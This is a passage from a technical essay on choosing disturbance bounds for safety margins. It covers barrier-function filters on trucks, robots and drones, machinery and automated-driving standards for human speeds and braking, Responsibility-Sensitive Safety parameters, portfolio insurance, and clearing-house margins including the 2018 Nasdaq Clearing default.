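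The floor is also a poor predictor of which settings meet the requirement. The setting with the best floor missed it by 1.27 metres, while one with a floor of −202.5 metres met it. Alan and colleagues note that the truck behaved almost identically with ε₀ = 4, λ = 0 and with ε₀ = 0.8, λ = 0.25, although the two floors differ by nearly 200 metres.

Part of the reason is that the theorem allows a disturbance of 4.5 m/s² to push the truck forward indefinitely, while a stop from 16 m/s at 5 m/s² takes only about three seconds. With a constant ε, a disturbance that short can push h from zero to only about a quarter of the full depth. The theorem also understates how strongly the filter responds near standstill. With ε₀ = 0.5 and λ = 0.4, the filter already commands braking of 4.5 m/s² at h = −1.7, enough to cancel the assumed disturbance. The truck would therefore probably stop just short of the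 car in this case, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

### What the replayed braking could test

Alan and colleagues recorded one hard stop and sent the same recording to the truck's controller in every run, because a human driver never brakes in exactly the same way twice and the variation would have made the settings hard to compare. A real car drove ahead to imitate the recorded motion, but only for visualisation. They calculated h from the recording.

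This was a sensible way to compare controllers, but the trials tested the truck's brakes and not the variety of human driving. Another driver might brake twice, or brake just after accelerating. Three runs are few even for the recorded stop, because the worst of three results bounds the next one with a probability of only 75% under the conformal rule. The setting that passed by 35 centimetres could easily fail in a fourth run, particularly since the robust controller's results varied more between runs than the other two controllers' did. The trials also do not show how a loaded trailer would change the delay, and therefore δ.

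The truck received the leader's acceleration by radio and the filter used it directly, so the leader's braking wasn't part of the disturbance. Suppose both vehicles travel at 16 m/s and the leader brakes at 10 m/s², but the acceleration reading doesn't arrive. The required gap then grows 8.4 metres per second faster than the filter calculates. This lowers h as fast as an error of 5.3 m/s² in the truck's brakes, which is above the δ of 4.5 that Alan and colleagues chose for the brakes alone. Behind a car without a transmitter, the truck would have to estimate the car's acceleration with its own sensors, or its designers would need a bound on how hard people brake.

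### Later tests on robots

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots*, tested an ISSf filter in simulation and on a humanoid robot 1.8 metres tall and weighing about 100 kilograms. In one hardware test, a person wearing a virtual-reality headset guided the robot's hands to move paper cups past a box. The person proposed the actions, and the filter corrected them when a hand came too close to the box. The disturbance was the difference between the joint speeds the filter commanded and those the robot produced.

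With ε = 30, the filter kept h at or above zero in all four approaches to the box. With ε = 50, h fell below zero in all three trials, by up to 8 centimetres. This distance is the overlap between the spheres that represented the hand and the box in the controller, and the box's sphere was larger than the box.

Lee and colleagues don't give a value for δ. They followed earlier advice to start with small values of α and ε and raise them until the robot performs well enough. The theorem implies that raising ε from 30 to 50 deepens the permitted excursion by two thirds, but calculating that depth in centimetres requires δ. They also don't measure how much the filter slowed the task.

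The ISSf filter was compared with ordinary barrier functions only in simulation, where the robot's limbs were 20% heavier than the controller assumed. The robot's hands followed paths that would have hit its torso without a filter. An ordinary filter prevented about half of the collisions. The ISSf filter with ε = 10 prevented all of them for α up to 30 per second, but at 35 or more the commands jittered near the boundary and some collisions returned.

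Kim and Sloth (2025), in *Robust Adaptive Time-Varying Control Barrier Function with Application to Robotic Surface Treatment*, used a robot arm to polish an aluminium plate. The arm had to keep its contact force within limits that changed near the edges of the plate. The force went outside these limits with an ordinary barrier filter, but stayed within them with a filter that combined ISSf with an allowance for the contact's unknown stiffness and damping.

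That allowance made the controller cautious, so Kim and Sloth used the arm's own measurements to narrow the range of possible values. This reduced the filter's conservatism, measured by the average of h, by about 30% on the real arm and 48% in simulation. The method assumes a limit on the disturbance in each measurement. They describe this limit as a tunable parameter and set it to 0.35 on the real arm and 0.0008 in simulation.

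Experimenters can also create the disturbance themselves. In *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026), a four-legged robot walked between obstacles with a 15-centimetre error added to its estimated position. The robust filter's error bound covered both this error and the natural drift of the estimate. In ten trials of each method, the robust filter prevented all collisions, while an ordinary barrier filter did not prevent them all. The test shows that the filter works when the bound is right, but not how to find a bound for an unplanned error.

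The filter in *LBA-CBF* (AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues, 2026) compares many possible models of the disturbance with the last few moments of flight and uses the one that fits best, rather than relying on one fixed worst case. In the hardware test, a small drone flew past an obstacle while a fan blew it sideways. The filter chose among 250,000 possible wind forces, each with components of up to 0.2 newtons. It kept the drone in the safe set in all eight flights, while a filter that assumed no wind failed in six. The designers still had to choose the range of forces, and the guarantee holds only if at least one of the retained models does not overestimate the real drone's safety.

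The worst-case robust filter ran only in simulation, where a drone had to pass through five windy gates. The drone stayed safe from all 26 starting points but never reached the goal, because it climbed out of the area within 0.35 seconds and didn't come back. The comparison with the adaptive filters was somewhat unfair, since this filter lacked the second barrier condition that let them steer sideways around obstacles.

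The adaptive filter reached the goal safely from every start, even when it had to satisfy the barrier condition for dozens of plausible models at once. In a further test that included randomly shifted courses, this extra caution raised the median closest distance to an obstacle from 16.7 to 26.7 centimetres. The method works because recent motion reveals the current wind. It is much harder to tell from a leader's last few moments of steady driving whether the driver is about to brake.

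## Measured human behaviour and safety standards

Designers of factory machinery had to quantify human behaviour long before anyone sold an automated car. For example, a light curtain is a row of light beams in front of a machine such as a press, and the press stops when a hand breaks a beam. The curtain must be far enough from the press that the press stops before the hand reaches it, so designers have to assume a maximum hand speed.

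### People near machines

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes a standard for calculating this distance, ISO 13855. In outline, the required distance is

S = KT + allowances,

where K is the speed at which a person or hand approaches and T is the time from detection until the machine is no longer dangerous. One of the allowances is for how far a hand can get past the detector before it reacts. ISO has long used 1.6 m/s for walking and 2 m/s for reaching.

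Suppose a robot needs 0.5 seconds to stop. Without the allowances, a walker needs 0.8 metres of separation and a reaching hand needs 1 metre. Someone running at 3 m/s covers 1.5 metres in that time. If the separation is only 0.8 metres, the runner reaches the robot after 0.27 seconds, just over halfway through its stop.

The current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), excludes running, jumping and falling, and applies only to people aged 14 or over. It describes its approach speeds as "time tested and proven in practical experience". A good accident record is evidence that the whole arrangement works, but it doesn't show how often people exceed those speeds. A factory could go years without an injury even if many workers walked faster than 1.6 m/s, because few people walk straight into a moving machine.

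Measurements suggest that many people walk faster than 1.6 m/s. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) reviewed studies of pedestrians for its own standard on automated driving and lists some of the results (IEEE, 2022). Walkers in one laboratory study averaged 1.5 m/s, with a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s. If their speeds followed a bell curve, about 31% exceeded 1.6 m/s. The fastest walker in another laboratory reached 1.8 m/s, and people at one pedestrian crossing averaged 1.93 m/s.

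The 1.6 m/s bound therefore has low coverage, but walkers who exceed it do so only slightly. During the robot's half-second stop, a person walking at 1.8 m/s travels only ten centimetres farther than at 1.6 m/s, and the allowances may absorb that. Runners exceed the bound by much more. The same review lists 4.0 m/s for jogging, 4.6 m/s for a pedestrian crossing a road illegally and 12.4 m/s for running, which is about the top speed of the world's best sprinters.

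A simple calculation shows how much more time the robot would spend stopped if the separation distance allowed for faster people. Suppose the robot's arm reaches one metre, and the robot stops whenever someone is within the separation distance of the area the arm can reach. Suppose also that people move around the workshop independently, with an average of one person per 100 square metres, and that nobody enters the arm's reach.

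| Assumed approach speed | Separation distance | Share of time the robot is stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 m/s | 0.8 m | 7% |
| 1.8 m/s | 0.9 m | 8% |
| 3 m/s | 1.5 m | 15% |
| 4 m/s | 2.0 m | 22% |
| 12.4 m/s | 6.2 m | 80% |

Allowing for the fastest walker in the laboratory barely increases the robot's downtime, but allowing for joggers triples it. Allowing for sprinters causes so much downtime that the robot is hardly worth buying. In a real factory, downtime depends mostly on where people work, and a robot that slows down or changes its path instead of stopping would lose less time.

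ISO published a new edition of ISO 10218-2, its standard for robot installations, in 2025 (*Robotics*). According to IBF Solutions, a machinery safety consultancy, the standard now includes three ways for people and robots to share a space. One is speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot keeps its distance from people it detects. The distance depends partly on how fast and from which direction a person approaches, so the designer needs a measured or assumed speed. If the robot moves, its own speed matters too. A mobile robot driving at 1 m/s towards someone walking towards it at 1.6 m/s could close a gap of 1.3 metres in half a second. In 2024, ISO added a calculation for such moving hazards, including cases where the person's direction of approach is unknown.

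Another of the three, power and force limiting, allows the robot to touch people but restricts how hard it can press or strike. IBF Solutions reports that the method has become much more important in recent years, and robots that use it usually operate without fences. The idea resembles input-to-state safety, since a small violation of the separation is acceptable if the contact is harmless, so it doesn't help when the robot holds a knife.

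### The standard for road users

A factory can forbid running and keep children out, but a car's designer can't do either on a public road. The IEEE standard for automated driving, IEEE 2846, therefore concerns behaviour that is "reasonably foreseeable", which it defines as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". It describes common traffic situations and specifies which quantities the designer has to make assumptions about in each. Some examples:

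| Situation | Assumptions about the other road user |
|---|---|
| Driving behind someone | Hardest braking |
| Driving with someone behind | Highest acceleration, gentlest braking, longest response time |
| Driving beside someone | Highest sideways speed and acceleration, longest response time |
| Someone on foot or a bicycle crossing | Highest speed, fastest change of direction, longest response time |

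The standard doesn't fix any of the values. A separate recommended practice from IEEE (2024) describes ways to choose them and to update them as a traffic situation develops. In 2025 IEEE amended the standard to add lane changes and more types of road user.

When IEEE presented the standard in early 2022, it could find only two numbers in existing regulations that might serve as precedents. German rules let designers assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s², the same value Alan and colleagues used for their truck. A United Nations rule for automated lane keeping classes braking above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre, but it applies to the automated car's own braking, so it is only indirectly an assumption about other road users.

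### How hard drivers brake

Drivers rarely brake anywhere near that hard. *Urban Deceleration Behavior Modes Under Scene Context* (2026) examined 1,219 braking events in Argoverse 2, a collection of recordings from American cities. The median peak deceleration was 1.19 m/s², and only 7.9% of the events reached 2.5 m/s². The car behind was never within two seconds of a collision when the braking began. On German motorways, *Highway traffic data* (2019) found that 0.9% of vehicles actively braked while a drone was filming them, and the hardest braking was 6.3 m/s².

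The limits that designers take from such recordings can be far too low. In *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) applied the IEEE method to nearly three hours of drone video from a university campus in Aachen, showing 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. They used the most extreme recorded value of each quantity as its bound. The hardest braking by a vehicle ahead in 328 cases was 2.01 m/s², a fifth of what the German rules allow for. Under the conformal rule, the largest of 328 values has an average coverage of 99.7% for the next case on the same streets, but it is not a limit on how hard anyone will ever brake.

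Pedestrians were less restrained, and one person crossing the road reached 8.24 m/s (about 30 km/h), which is either a fast sprint or a tracking error. An extreme value is a poor basis for a bound, partly because it may come from a single tracking error.

Much larger collections exist. *The Surface Accelerations Reference* summarises 34 million miles of driving by about 3,500 Americans, or roughly a million hours if they averaged 34 miles an hour. Engineers can use a record of that size to study events that happen once in thousands of hours, but they would still have to check that it matches the roads and the period in which their car will drive.

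### From records to a foreseeable limit

The United Nations lane-keeping rule also requires that the system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2023) gives this requirement a numerical meaning. It starts with how often, per hour of driving, a regulator would accept a situation being more extreme than some limit. It then chooses the limit so that this accepted rate equals the rate at which the situation occurs multiplied by the probability that it exceeds the limit.

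The data came from 20 experienced drivers who each drove a 50-kilometre route six times, for a total of 63 hours. The car in front braked 1,300 times, or 20.6 times an hour. The limit has to cover 99.5% of these events if the regulator accepts one exceedance every ten hours, and 99.95% if it accepts one every hundred hours.

De Gelder and Op den Camp estimated the limits on the leader's average braking in two ways. The first, kernel density estimation, replaces every recorded event with a small bell curve and adds the curves together. The second fits a curve designed for extreme values to only the hardest tenth of the braking events.

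| Accepted exceedances | Kernel method | Extreme-value method |
|---|---|---|
| One in 10 hours | 3.01 m/s² | 2.34 m/s² |
| One in 100 hours | 5.41 m/s² | 3.36 m/s² |

Part of the difference arises because the kernel version also limits the leader's initial speed, which uses up some of the accepted exceedances. But 63 hours of driving is also too little data to estimate events that happen once in a hundred hours, so the answer depends on the shape of the curve beyond the data.

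Two reasonable analyses of the same drives can lead to road capacities that differ by a factor of two, because they give different values for the leader's braking. Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, and the follower reacts in 0.5 seconds and never brakes harder than 3 m/s², for its passengers' comfort. By the stopping-distance rule, it needs a gap of 17 metres if the leader brakes at 3.36 m/s² and 40 metres if the leader brakes at 5.41 m/s². With five-metre cars, a lane would carry about 3,250 cars an hour in the first case and 1,610 in the second.

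For much rarer events, the fitted extreme-value curve eventually predicts harder braking than a car can achieve. Its published parameters imply braking of about 15 m/s² once in a billion hours, well beyond the grip of ordinary tyres. Where the curve exceeds the physical limit, a designer should use the limit instead, because it is lower and more reliable.

The recordings also contain 297 cut-ins. The kernel method gives a smallest foreseeable gap of 3.1 metres if one exceedance in ten hours is acceptable, and 0.9 metres if one in a hundred hours is acceptable. A car can't avoid every collision that might follow such a cut-in, which is why the United Nations rule also includes the word "preventable".

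De Gelder and Op den Camp count a collision as preventable if a skilled and attentive driver would have avoided it. Their simulated driver reacts in 0.92 seconds on average and can brake at up to 6 m/s². This driver failed to avoid a collision in about 0.08% of the cases where the car ahead braked and 0.2% of the cut-ins. At the recorded rates of these events, that amounts to a crash about every 39 hours of driving. Real drivers usually go years without one, so either the simulated situations must be too dangerous or the simulated driver too poor at avoiding collisions. The simulated driver responds only to the car directly ahead and never steers around it, while a real driver can look further ahead and brake early. A regulator who used these results unadjusted would excuse many collisions that people avoid every day.

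### Setting the parameters of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Intel's *Parameter Discussion* for its Responsibility-Sensitive Safety software suggests a response time of 1 second for an automated car and 2 seconds for everyone else. It also suggests an acceleration of up to 3.5 m/s², and braking of at least 4 m/s² by the following car and at most 8 m/s² by the leader. The braking rates come from a rule of thumb in German driving schools. Intel acknowledges that modern cars can brake at up to 12 m/s² but wants to avoid a gap too long for a car to take part in dense traffic.

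At 50 km/h, these values require an automated car to keep a gap of 41 metres. Raising the leader's braking from 8 to 12 m/s² adds only 4 metres. Fifteen of the 41 metres come from assuming that the automated car may be accelerating when the leader brakes. Without that assumption, the gap would be 26 metres, close to the 25 that German drivers learn to keep. So in this case, most of the conservatism comes from allowing for the automated car's own behaviour.

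Intel's values for sideways motion show more clearly how a bound can be chosen to keep a car usable. Two cars, each two metres wide and centred in adjacent three-metre lanes, each have half a metre between their side and the lane marking. If the model let either car swerve further than that, neither could ever pass the other. Intel therefore assumes a sideways acceleration of at most 0.2 m/s², followed by sideways braking of at least 0.8 m/s². With a response time of 2 seconds, these values give a maximum swerve of exactly half a metre.

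*Highway traffic data* contains sideways accelerations of up to 1.6 m/s², eight times the assumed maximum of 0.2 m/s². A car that kept this up for two seconds would move 3.2 metres sideways, more than the width of the lane. Drivers rarely do that next to another car, but the assumed maximum comes from the width of the lane, not from measurements of how people swerve.

Elli (2021), in *AV Safety Metrics*, instead took the parameters from three hours of traffic data, covering more than 30,000 vehicles at two places on Los Angeles freeways. Elli separated out the critical cases, those with braking of 4 m/s² or harder, which made up 0.15% of the total. Elli then used a search program to find the parameters that brought the model's required gap as close as possible to the gaps that drivers actually kept. Huang, Elli and colleagues (2021), in *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving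 Safety*, describe using the ordinary and critical cases to check each other. For example, the required gap fitted to ordinary driving must be at least as long as the real gaps in the critical cases.

The fitted response time was 1.92 seconds, close to Intel's suggestion for human drivers. But the search adjusted four parameters to match a single distance, and different combinations can give nearly the same gap. For instance, a long response time can make up for an assumption that leaders brake gently. The fitted braking rates therefore do not measure how hard anyone brakes. For an automated car, Elli then replaced the 1.92 seconds with 0.5, which shortens the required gap at 20 m/s by at least 28 metres. If the long response time had been making up for an underestimate of how hard leaders brake, the shorter gap would be unsafe.

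### What stricter assumptions cost in traffic

If every car kept Intel's 41-metre gap at 50 km/h, a lane of five-metre cars would carry about 1,080 cars an hour, compared with 1,670 at the 25 metres taught in driving school. Ahn and Kim review earlier work in *Assessment of the RSS Model Suitability using Graph Neural Network* and report that most simulation studies found the model safe but harmful to traffic flow, because it required longer gaps than necessary.

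*Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety* (Hassanin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested a less cautious version of the rule on 6,146 car-following cases from Shanghai, including 223 near-crashes. This version replaces the highest possible acceleration in the formula with the car's actual acceleration a moment earlier, and adds a gap to keep when stopped. Simulated cars using it drove faster on average and closer together than cars using the original rule. In most of the near-crashes, the shortest time to collision averaged about 1.6 seconds with human drivers and between 3.4 and 4.1 seconds in simulation, depending on the controller.

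This result suggests that the original rule could require much less distance without becoming more dangerous than human driving. The reduction comes from the same assumption that accounts for 15 metres of Intel's gap. Intel considered a similar change and rejected it, partly because the software would have to account for every unintended acceleration, such as that caused by a downhill slope.

Ahn and Kim derived a rule from the gaps that drivers kept in accident-free traffic on German motorways. When both cars travel steadily at 30 m/s (108 km/h), their formula gives a gap of 16 metres. A driver who reacts in 0.92 seconds covers 28 metres before braking, so the cars would collide if the leader braked as hard as the follower can. The recorded drivers avoided accidents because nobody ahead of them stopped that hard, and a rule based on their gaps therefore does not ensure that a follower can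 stop in time.

### What people should do and what they can do

IEEE argues for foreseeability by comparing automated cars with human drivers. Drivers don't normally plan for the car ahead to brake as hard as physics allows, or for every pedestrian on the pavement to leap into the road. An automated car that planned for these events could hardly drive in a city. Stating the assumptions explicitly also lets a regulator examine them before a crash, whereas companies would otherwise hide them in their software.

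They also help to assign responsibility afterwards. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model* argues that what counts as a dangerous situation, a proper response or blame was still open to interpretation, and that neither test mileage nor strict obedience to traffic law is enough to ensure safety. Mobileye, which developed the model, wanted a formal definition that industry and regulators could debate. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) calls it unrealistic to expect all drivers to follow the rules exactly, but uses the rules to work out who is responsible in simulated accidents.

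However, no rule can make every driver obey it. Qi (2024), in *Dilemma of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in Longitudinal Mixed Autonomous Vehicles Flow*, concludes that the model can't guarantee safety by itself when automated cars share the road with human drivers. The definition of "reasonably foreseeable" can also shift. As companies record more driving, they will be able to measure the rates of rarer events, so more behaviour will count as foreseeable unless a regulator sets a threshold like the one de Gelder and Op den Camp use.

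It helps to separate what a body or a vehicle can do from what a person chooses to do within those limits.

| Quantity | Physical limit | Assumed in design | Found in recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed on foot | About 12.4 m/s | 1.6 m/s near machines | 8.24 m/s |
| Hardest braking by the car ahead | About 12 m/s² | 8 or 10 m/s² | 6.3 m/s² |
| Highest sideways acceleration | Grip of the tyres | 0.2 m/s² | 1.6 m/s² |
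| Gentlest braking by the driver behind | Zero | 4 m/s² | Almost zero |

For the first three quantities, a designer can calculate how much margin the worst case would require. The assumptions about braking by the car ahead are already close to the physical limit, so the few extra metres needed to cover the worst case may be worth adding. Regulators could not sensibly remove the need for them by limiting how hard cars brake, because drivers sometimes need full braking to avoid hitting someone. Intel considers a limit on acceleration more likely. Software could enforce that limit in every new car, which would make the assumption about acceleration true.

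The last quantity is different because the designer needs the driver behind to brake, and nothing physical makes that driver brake or notice in time that braking is necessary. In 352 cases, Certad and colleagues found a minimum of 0.0001 m/s² for drivers behind, presumably because many of them had no reason to slow down. To get a useful bound from recordings, engineers would have to pick out the moments when a driver needed to brake hard, and collect enough of them to include distracted drivers, such as those looking at their phones.

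## Market price moves and financial margins

Financial firms have far better records of past disturbances than carmakers do, because exchanges store the price of every trade. The firms also hold their margins in money, so the cost of those margins is easy to calculate.

### A floor under an investor's wealth

Suppose an investor has €100 and never wants to have less than €80. Constant proportion portfolio insurance is a rule for deciding how much of the money to put into shares. If V is the investor's wealth and F is the floor, the investor holds

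m(V − F)

in shares and puts the rest into safe bonds. V − F is the cushion, and the multiplier m is a fixed number greater than 1. With m = 4, the investor starts with €80 in shares. If the shares fall by 5%, they are worth €76 and the cushion is down to €16. The rule now allows only €64 in shares, so the investor sells €12 worth.

Jessen, in *Constant Proportion Portfolio Insurance*, credits the rule to the economist Fischer Black. The rule differs from the portfolio insurance of 1987, in which investors used option theory to decide how much to sell.

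The rule resembles a barrier condition with the cushion h = V − F. If we ignore interest, a fall in share prices at a rate of ρ per day shrinks the cushion at a rate of mρh. If prices never fall faster than ρ, h' ≥ −mρh, which is the barrier condition with α(h) = mρh. The cushion can then approach zero but never reach it.

The comparison is only an analogy, because the rule is older than control barrier functions and share prices have no known maximum rate of fall. The effect of a price change also scales with the investor's holding. An investor can therefore remove the disturbance entirely by selling all the shares, while a driver cannot remove the disturbance from the car ahead.

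### When the price jumps

Prices sometimes fall before the investor can sell. A fall by a fraction ℓ then costs the investor ℓm(V − F) and leaves a cushion of (V − F)(1 − mℓ), so the investor stays at or above the floor only if ℓ ≤ 1/m.

On 19 October 1987 the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by about 20.5%. In the table, that fall happens in a single jump, and the investor starts with €100 and a floor of €80.

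| Multiplier m | Shares held at the start | Wealth after a 20.5% fall | Gain from a 10% rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | €40 | €91.80 | €4 |
| 4 | €80 | €83.60 | €8 |
| 5 | €100 | €79.50 | €10 |
| 8 | €160 (partly borrowed) | €67.20 | €16 |

With m = 5 the investor ends 50 cents below the floor. Choosing m = 4 avoids this but gives up a fifth of the gain whenever prices rise. The real fall took a whole trading day, so an investor might have sold some shares on the way down. If the fall had come in ten equal steps, with a sale after each, m = 5 would have left €86, but only if there were buyers at every step.

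An investor whose wealth drops below the floor moves everything into bonds, and nothing then raises the wealth back to the floor. The cruise-control filter, by contrast, makes a car that is too close to the one ahead drop back.

Cont and Tankov (2007), in *Constant Proportion Portfolio Insurance in presence of Jumps in Asset Prices*, explain that in the standard model of share prices, with continuous trading and no jumps, the portfolio's value never falls below the floor, however large the multiplier m. As long as shares are expected to earn more than bonds, the investor can then raise the expected return without limit, and apparently without risk, by choosing a larger m.

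They therefore fitted a model with jumps to ten years of daily prices for Microsoft and General Motors, ending in December 2006. A multiplier of about 5.5 for Microsoft, or 6 for General Motors, gives a 5% chance of breaking the floor within five years. The risk rises steeply around those values. Their formula, with their figures for Microsoft, gives a five-year probability of 0.2% at m = 4, about 3% at m = 5, 13% at m = 6 and 58% at m = 8.

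These probabilities depend heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution. Under the Microsoft model with m = 5, a jump of 20% or more happens about once in 175 years, and ten years of prices are too few to check that. The estimate of how hard drivers brake once in a hundred hours had the same weakness.

The size of a loss also depends on how well the fund has done beforehand. At m = 5, the average jump that breaks the floor takes the fund below the floor by about a tenth of the cushion. In the period studied, Microsoft's expected return was about 30% a year, while General Motors' was around zero. A fund holding Microsoft would therefore tend to build a larger cushion and buy more shares before the jump. Cont and Tankov found that its average loss would be much larger than the General Motors fund's, although the two were about equally likely to lose.

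Some fund managers pay others to take the risk of a sudden drop. They issue "crash notes", which pay the buyer extra interest every quarter unless the portfolio suddenly drops by more than, for example, 5%. If it does, the buyer gets back only part of the money. The extra interest is what the manager pays for a bound on jumps.

### Initial margin at clearing houses

The ratio 1/m is the cushion divided by the value of the shares, so the condition ℓ ≤ 1/m requires the cushion to be at least as large as the loss from the largest sudden fall. Clearing houses apply the same idea to traders.

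A clearing house, or central counterparty, becomes the buyer to the seller and the seller to the buyer in a trade, so if one side fails to pay, the other still gets its money. The clearing house protects itself with two kinds of margin. Variation margin covers price changes that have already happened. In derivatives markets, the clearing house collects it from the losing side, usually every day, and passes it to the winning side. Initial margin is collateral that the clearing house keeps in case a trader stops paying. It has to cover any further loss while the clearing house sells off the trader's position.

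To set initial margin, a clearing house estimates how much a position could lose over the time needed to sell it, at a stated level of confidence. International principles published in 2012 require at least 99% confidence. In the survey reported in BCBS, CPMI and IOSCO's *Review of margining practices* (2022), clearing houses assumed that selling exchange-traded derivatives would take one to five days, and the vast majority used 99%. The assumed time matters a lot because, if price moves on different days are independent, a typical five-day move is about 2.2 times a one-day move.

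A margin with 99% coverage allows losses to exceed it on about 2.5 of every 250 trading days. Most of these exceedances cost the clearing house nothing, because the trader pays the loss. The clearing house loses money only when a trader defaults and the margin is too small. But the two tend to happen together, because a large price move often causes the default.

A margin that covers 99% of price moves does not limit how far the other 1% can exceed it. If price moves follow a bell curve and the margin covers exactly 99% of them, the average move that exceeds the margin is about 15% larger than the margin. If they follow a distribution with fatter tails (Student's t with three degrees of freedom) and coverage is the same, the average is 54% larger.

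### The default at Nasdaq Clearing

Einar Aas, a Norwegian trader, had bet that German and Nordic electricity prices would move closer together, but in 2018 weather forecasts and a change in German policy on carbon emissions drove them apart. On 10 September the gap widened so much that Nasdaq Clearing, a Swedish clearing house, demanded more margin during the day. Aas couldn't pay in full, and the clearing house declared a default the next morning. The figures below come from Nasdaq Clearing's *Further information regarding Member Default* (2018).

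| Change in the gap between German and Nordic prices | Euros per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| 99% of daily changes since 2011 | below 1 |
| Largest daily change before the default | 1.60 |
| Largest change the margin was meant to cover | about 4 |
| Change on 10 September 2018 | 5.56 |

The margin was two and a half times the largest daily change in about seven years, but it covered only 72% of the move on 10 September. The gap had also widened on each of the five previous trading days, by €2.65 in total, so Aas had already been losing money. None of those five changes was large enough to raise an alarm.

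According to the clearing house's description, quoted in Varma's *Lessons from the Nasdaq Clearing Default*, the margin had to cover at least 99.2% of all two-day price moves in the previous 12 months. The clearing house then added a 25% buffer. A year has about 250 such moves, so up to two of them could exceed the margin before the buffer was added.

Besides the problem with the data, the clearing house had halved the margin on the assumption that German and Nordic prices would keep moving in parallel, according to *Two defaults at CCPs, 10 years apart* (Bank for International Settlements, BIS Quarterly Review, 2018). Without this discount, the margin would presumably have covered a change of about €8, which was more than the day's move.

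Aas also held a large part of a shrinking market but paid no extra margin for it. A position of that size is expensive to sell, because few traders can take it on and the sale moves the price. The loss the clearing house had to cover therefore depended partly on how much it had let one trader buy. Four other members bid for the position in an auction, and the winning bid left a loss of €114 million beyond Aas's collateral. Nasdaq Clearing paid €7 million of this from its own capital. The other €107 million came from a €166 million fund that the other members had paid into.

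When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, a London clearing house had to dispose of interest-rate contracts with a face value of $9 trillion. Doing so used only about a third of the margin the clearing house held. Lehman's portfolio was far larger than Aas's, but it was fairly balanced and traded in a much larger market.

FIA's *Deconstructing a Default* (2018), from a trade association for the derivatives industry, records how other firms reacted. An executive at Citigroup complained that members had paid for someone else's losses: "That's not defaulter pays." The head of a rival clearing house said it would have charged extra margin for a position of that size, and that the charge would have covered the loss. This claim was made in hindsight, but charges for large positions address the weakness, which a higher confidence level would not. The Swedish regulator later fined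 Nasdaq Clearing 300 million kronor over its supervision and margining of Aas, according to *Nasdaq whacked with $36 million fine over Aas default*.

Coverage statistics can look good even after a loss like this. *Nasdaq default came at time of mass margin breaches* reports 49 breaches at the commodities service as of the end of September 2018. If this count covers a year and the service tested one account for each of its 166 members every day, margins fell short in about 0.1% of tests. The service would then have easily met a 99% target in the year when one trader's default used up most of its members' fund.

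Margin large enough to cover the 10 September move would have required 39% more collateral from every trader with a similar position, so a trader with a fixed amount of collateral could have held a position only 72% as large. Removing the discount for prices that move in parallel would have doubled the collateral, including for traders whose positions were small enough to sell easily.

### The margin calls of March 2020

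Clearing houses raise initial margin as prices become more volatile, which protects them but requires traders to post more collateral when markets are already under stress. BCBS, CPMI and IOSCO found that at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, daily calls for variation margin rose from about $25 billion in February 2020 to a peak of $140 billion on 9 March. Required initial margin rose by about $300 billion, or 40%, between the end of February and the middle of March. Traders also deposited $115 billion more than the clearing houses required.

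Initial margin rose by about 20% for interest-rate and currency contracts, by 62% for exchange-traded derivatives and by more than 300% for shares. Some of the largest clearing houses raised their requirements by more than half within five days.

The review asked clearing houses to recalculate the margin on a portfolio that stayed the same throughout the month, to test whether the increase came from traders taking on larger positions. The margin on these fixed portfolios rose by about as much as the actual total, so most of the increase came from volatile prices and the way the margin models responded to them.

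Variation margin passes from losing traders to winning ones and so stays in the market, while the clearing house keeps the initial margin it collects from traders. This is why a $300 billion increase in initial margin can strain traders more than daily variation payments of a similar total.

The higher margins protected the clearing houses. Many had exceedances in February and March, but these generally amounted to less than 15% of the funds they held against defaults. At clearing houses that handle debt securities, they peaked at 30%.

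For contracts that traders settle directly with each other, most banks calculate initial margin with a standard model that responds slowly to volatility, and in March 2020 those requirements hardly changed. But losses exceeded the margin on more than 5% of the portfolios that intermediaries tested, compared with less than 1% in February. The average excess loss grew from under $5 million to over $100 million. Traders avoided a sudden call for more initial margin, but the margin they had posted covered far less of the risk than intended.

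### Selling to meet a margin call

A margin call can force a trader to sell, and the sale can push the price down further. Suppose a trader holds a position worth €1,000, posts the minimum margin of 10% and has no other cash. If the price falls by 2%, the trader loses €20, which leaves a position worth €980 and €80 of collateral. That collateral supports a position of only €800, so the trader has to sell €180 worth. If the clearing house also raises the margin requirement to 14%, the collateral supports only €571, and the trader has to sell €409 worth.

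When many traders do this together, they can create the kind of feedback loop that the small-gain theorem describes. At a 10% margin, each further 1% fall in price forces a trader to sell 9% of the position, compared with 4% at a 20% margin. A high margin in calm times therefore weakens the loop, but raising the margin during a fall adds to the pressure to sell. The portfolio insurance rule produces the same pattern. With m = 5, the investor's cushion is 20% of the value of the shares held, and a 1% fall requires the investor to sell 4% of them.

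Evidence from March 2020 suggests that margin calls contributed to the selling but weren't its main cause. A review by BCBS, CPMI and IOSCO found that clients of clearing members met their largest margin calls mostly with cash they already had, but also sold more assets and borrowed more against securities than in February. Others, such as investment funds facing withdrawals, were raising cash at the same time. The review concludes that these combined attempts to raise cash appear to have spread the stress and increased the need for central banks to step in.

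Most firms coped, partly because central banks supported the markets. Of the clients surveyed, 55% reported that centrally cleared derivatives had not increased their need for cash, and clients generally avoided selling assets at distressed prices. However, the surveys covered only a sample of clients, and regulators lacked much of the data needed to trace who sold which assets to pay whom. Nobody can therefore say how far prices would have fallen without the central banks' support, or how much of that fall margin calls would have caused.

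### Steadier margins and what they cost

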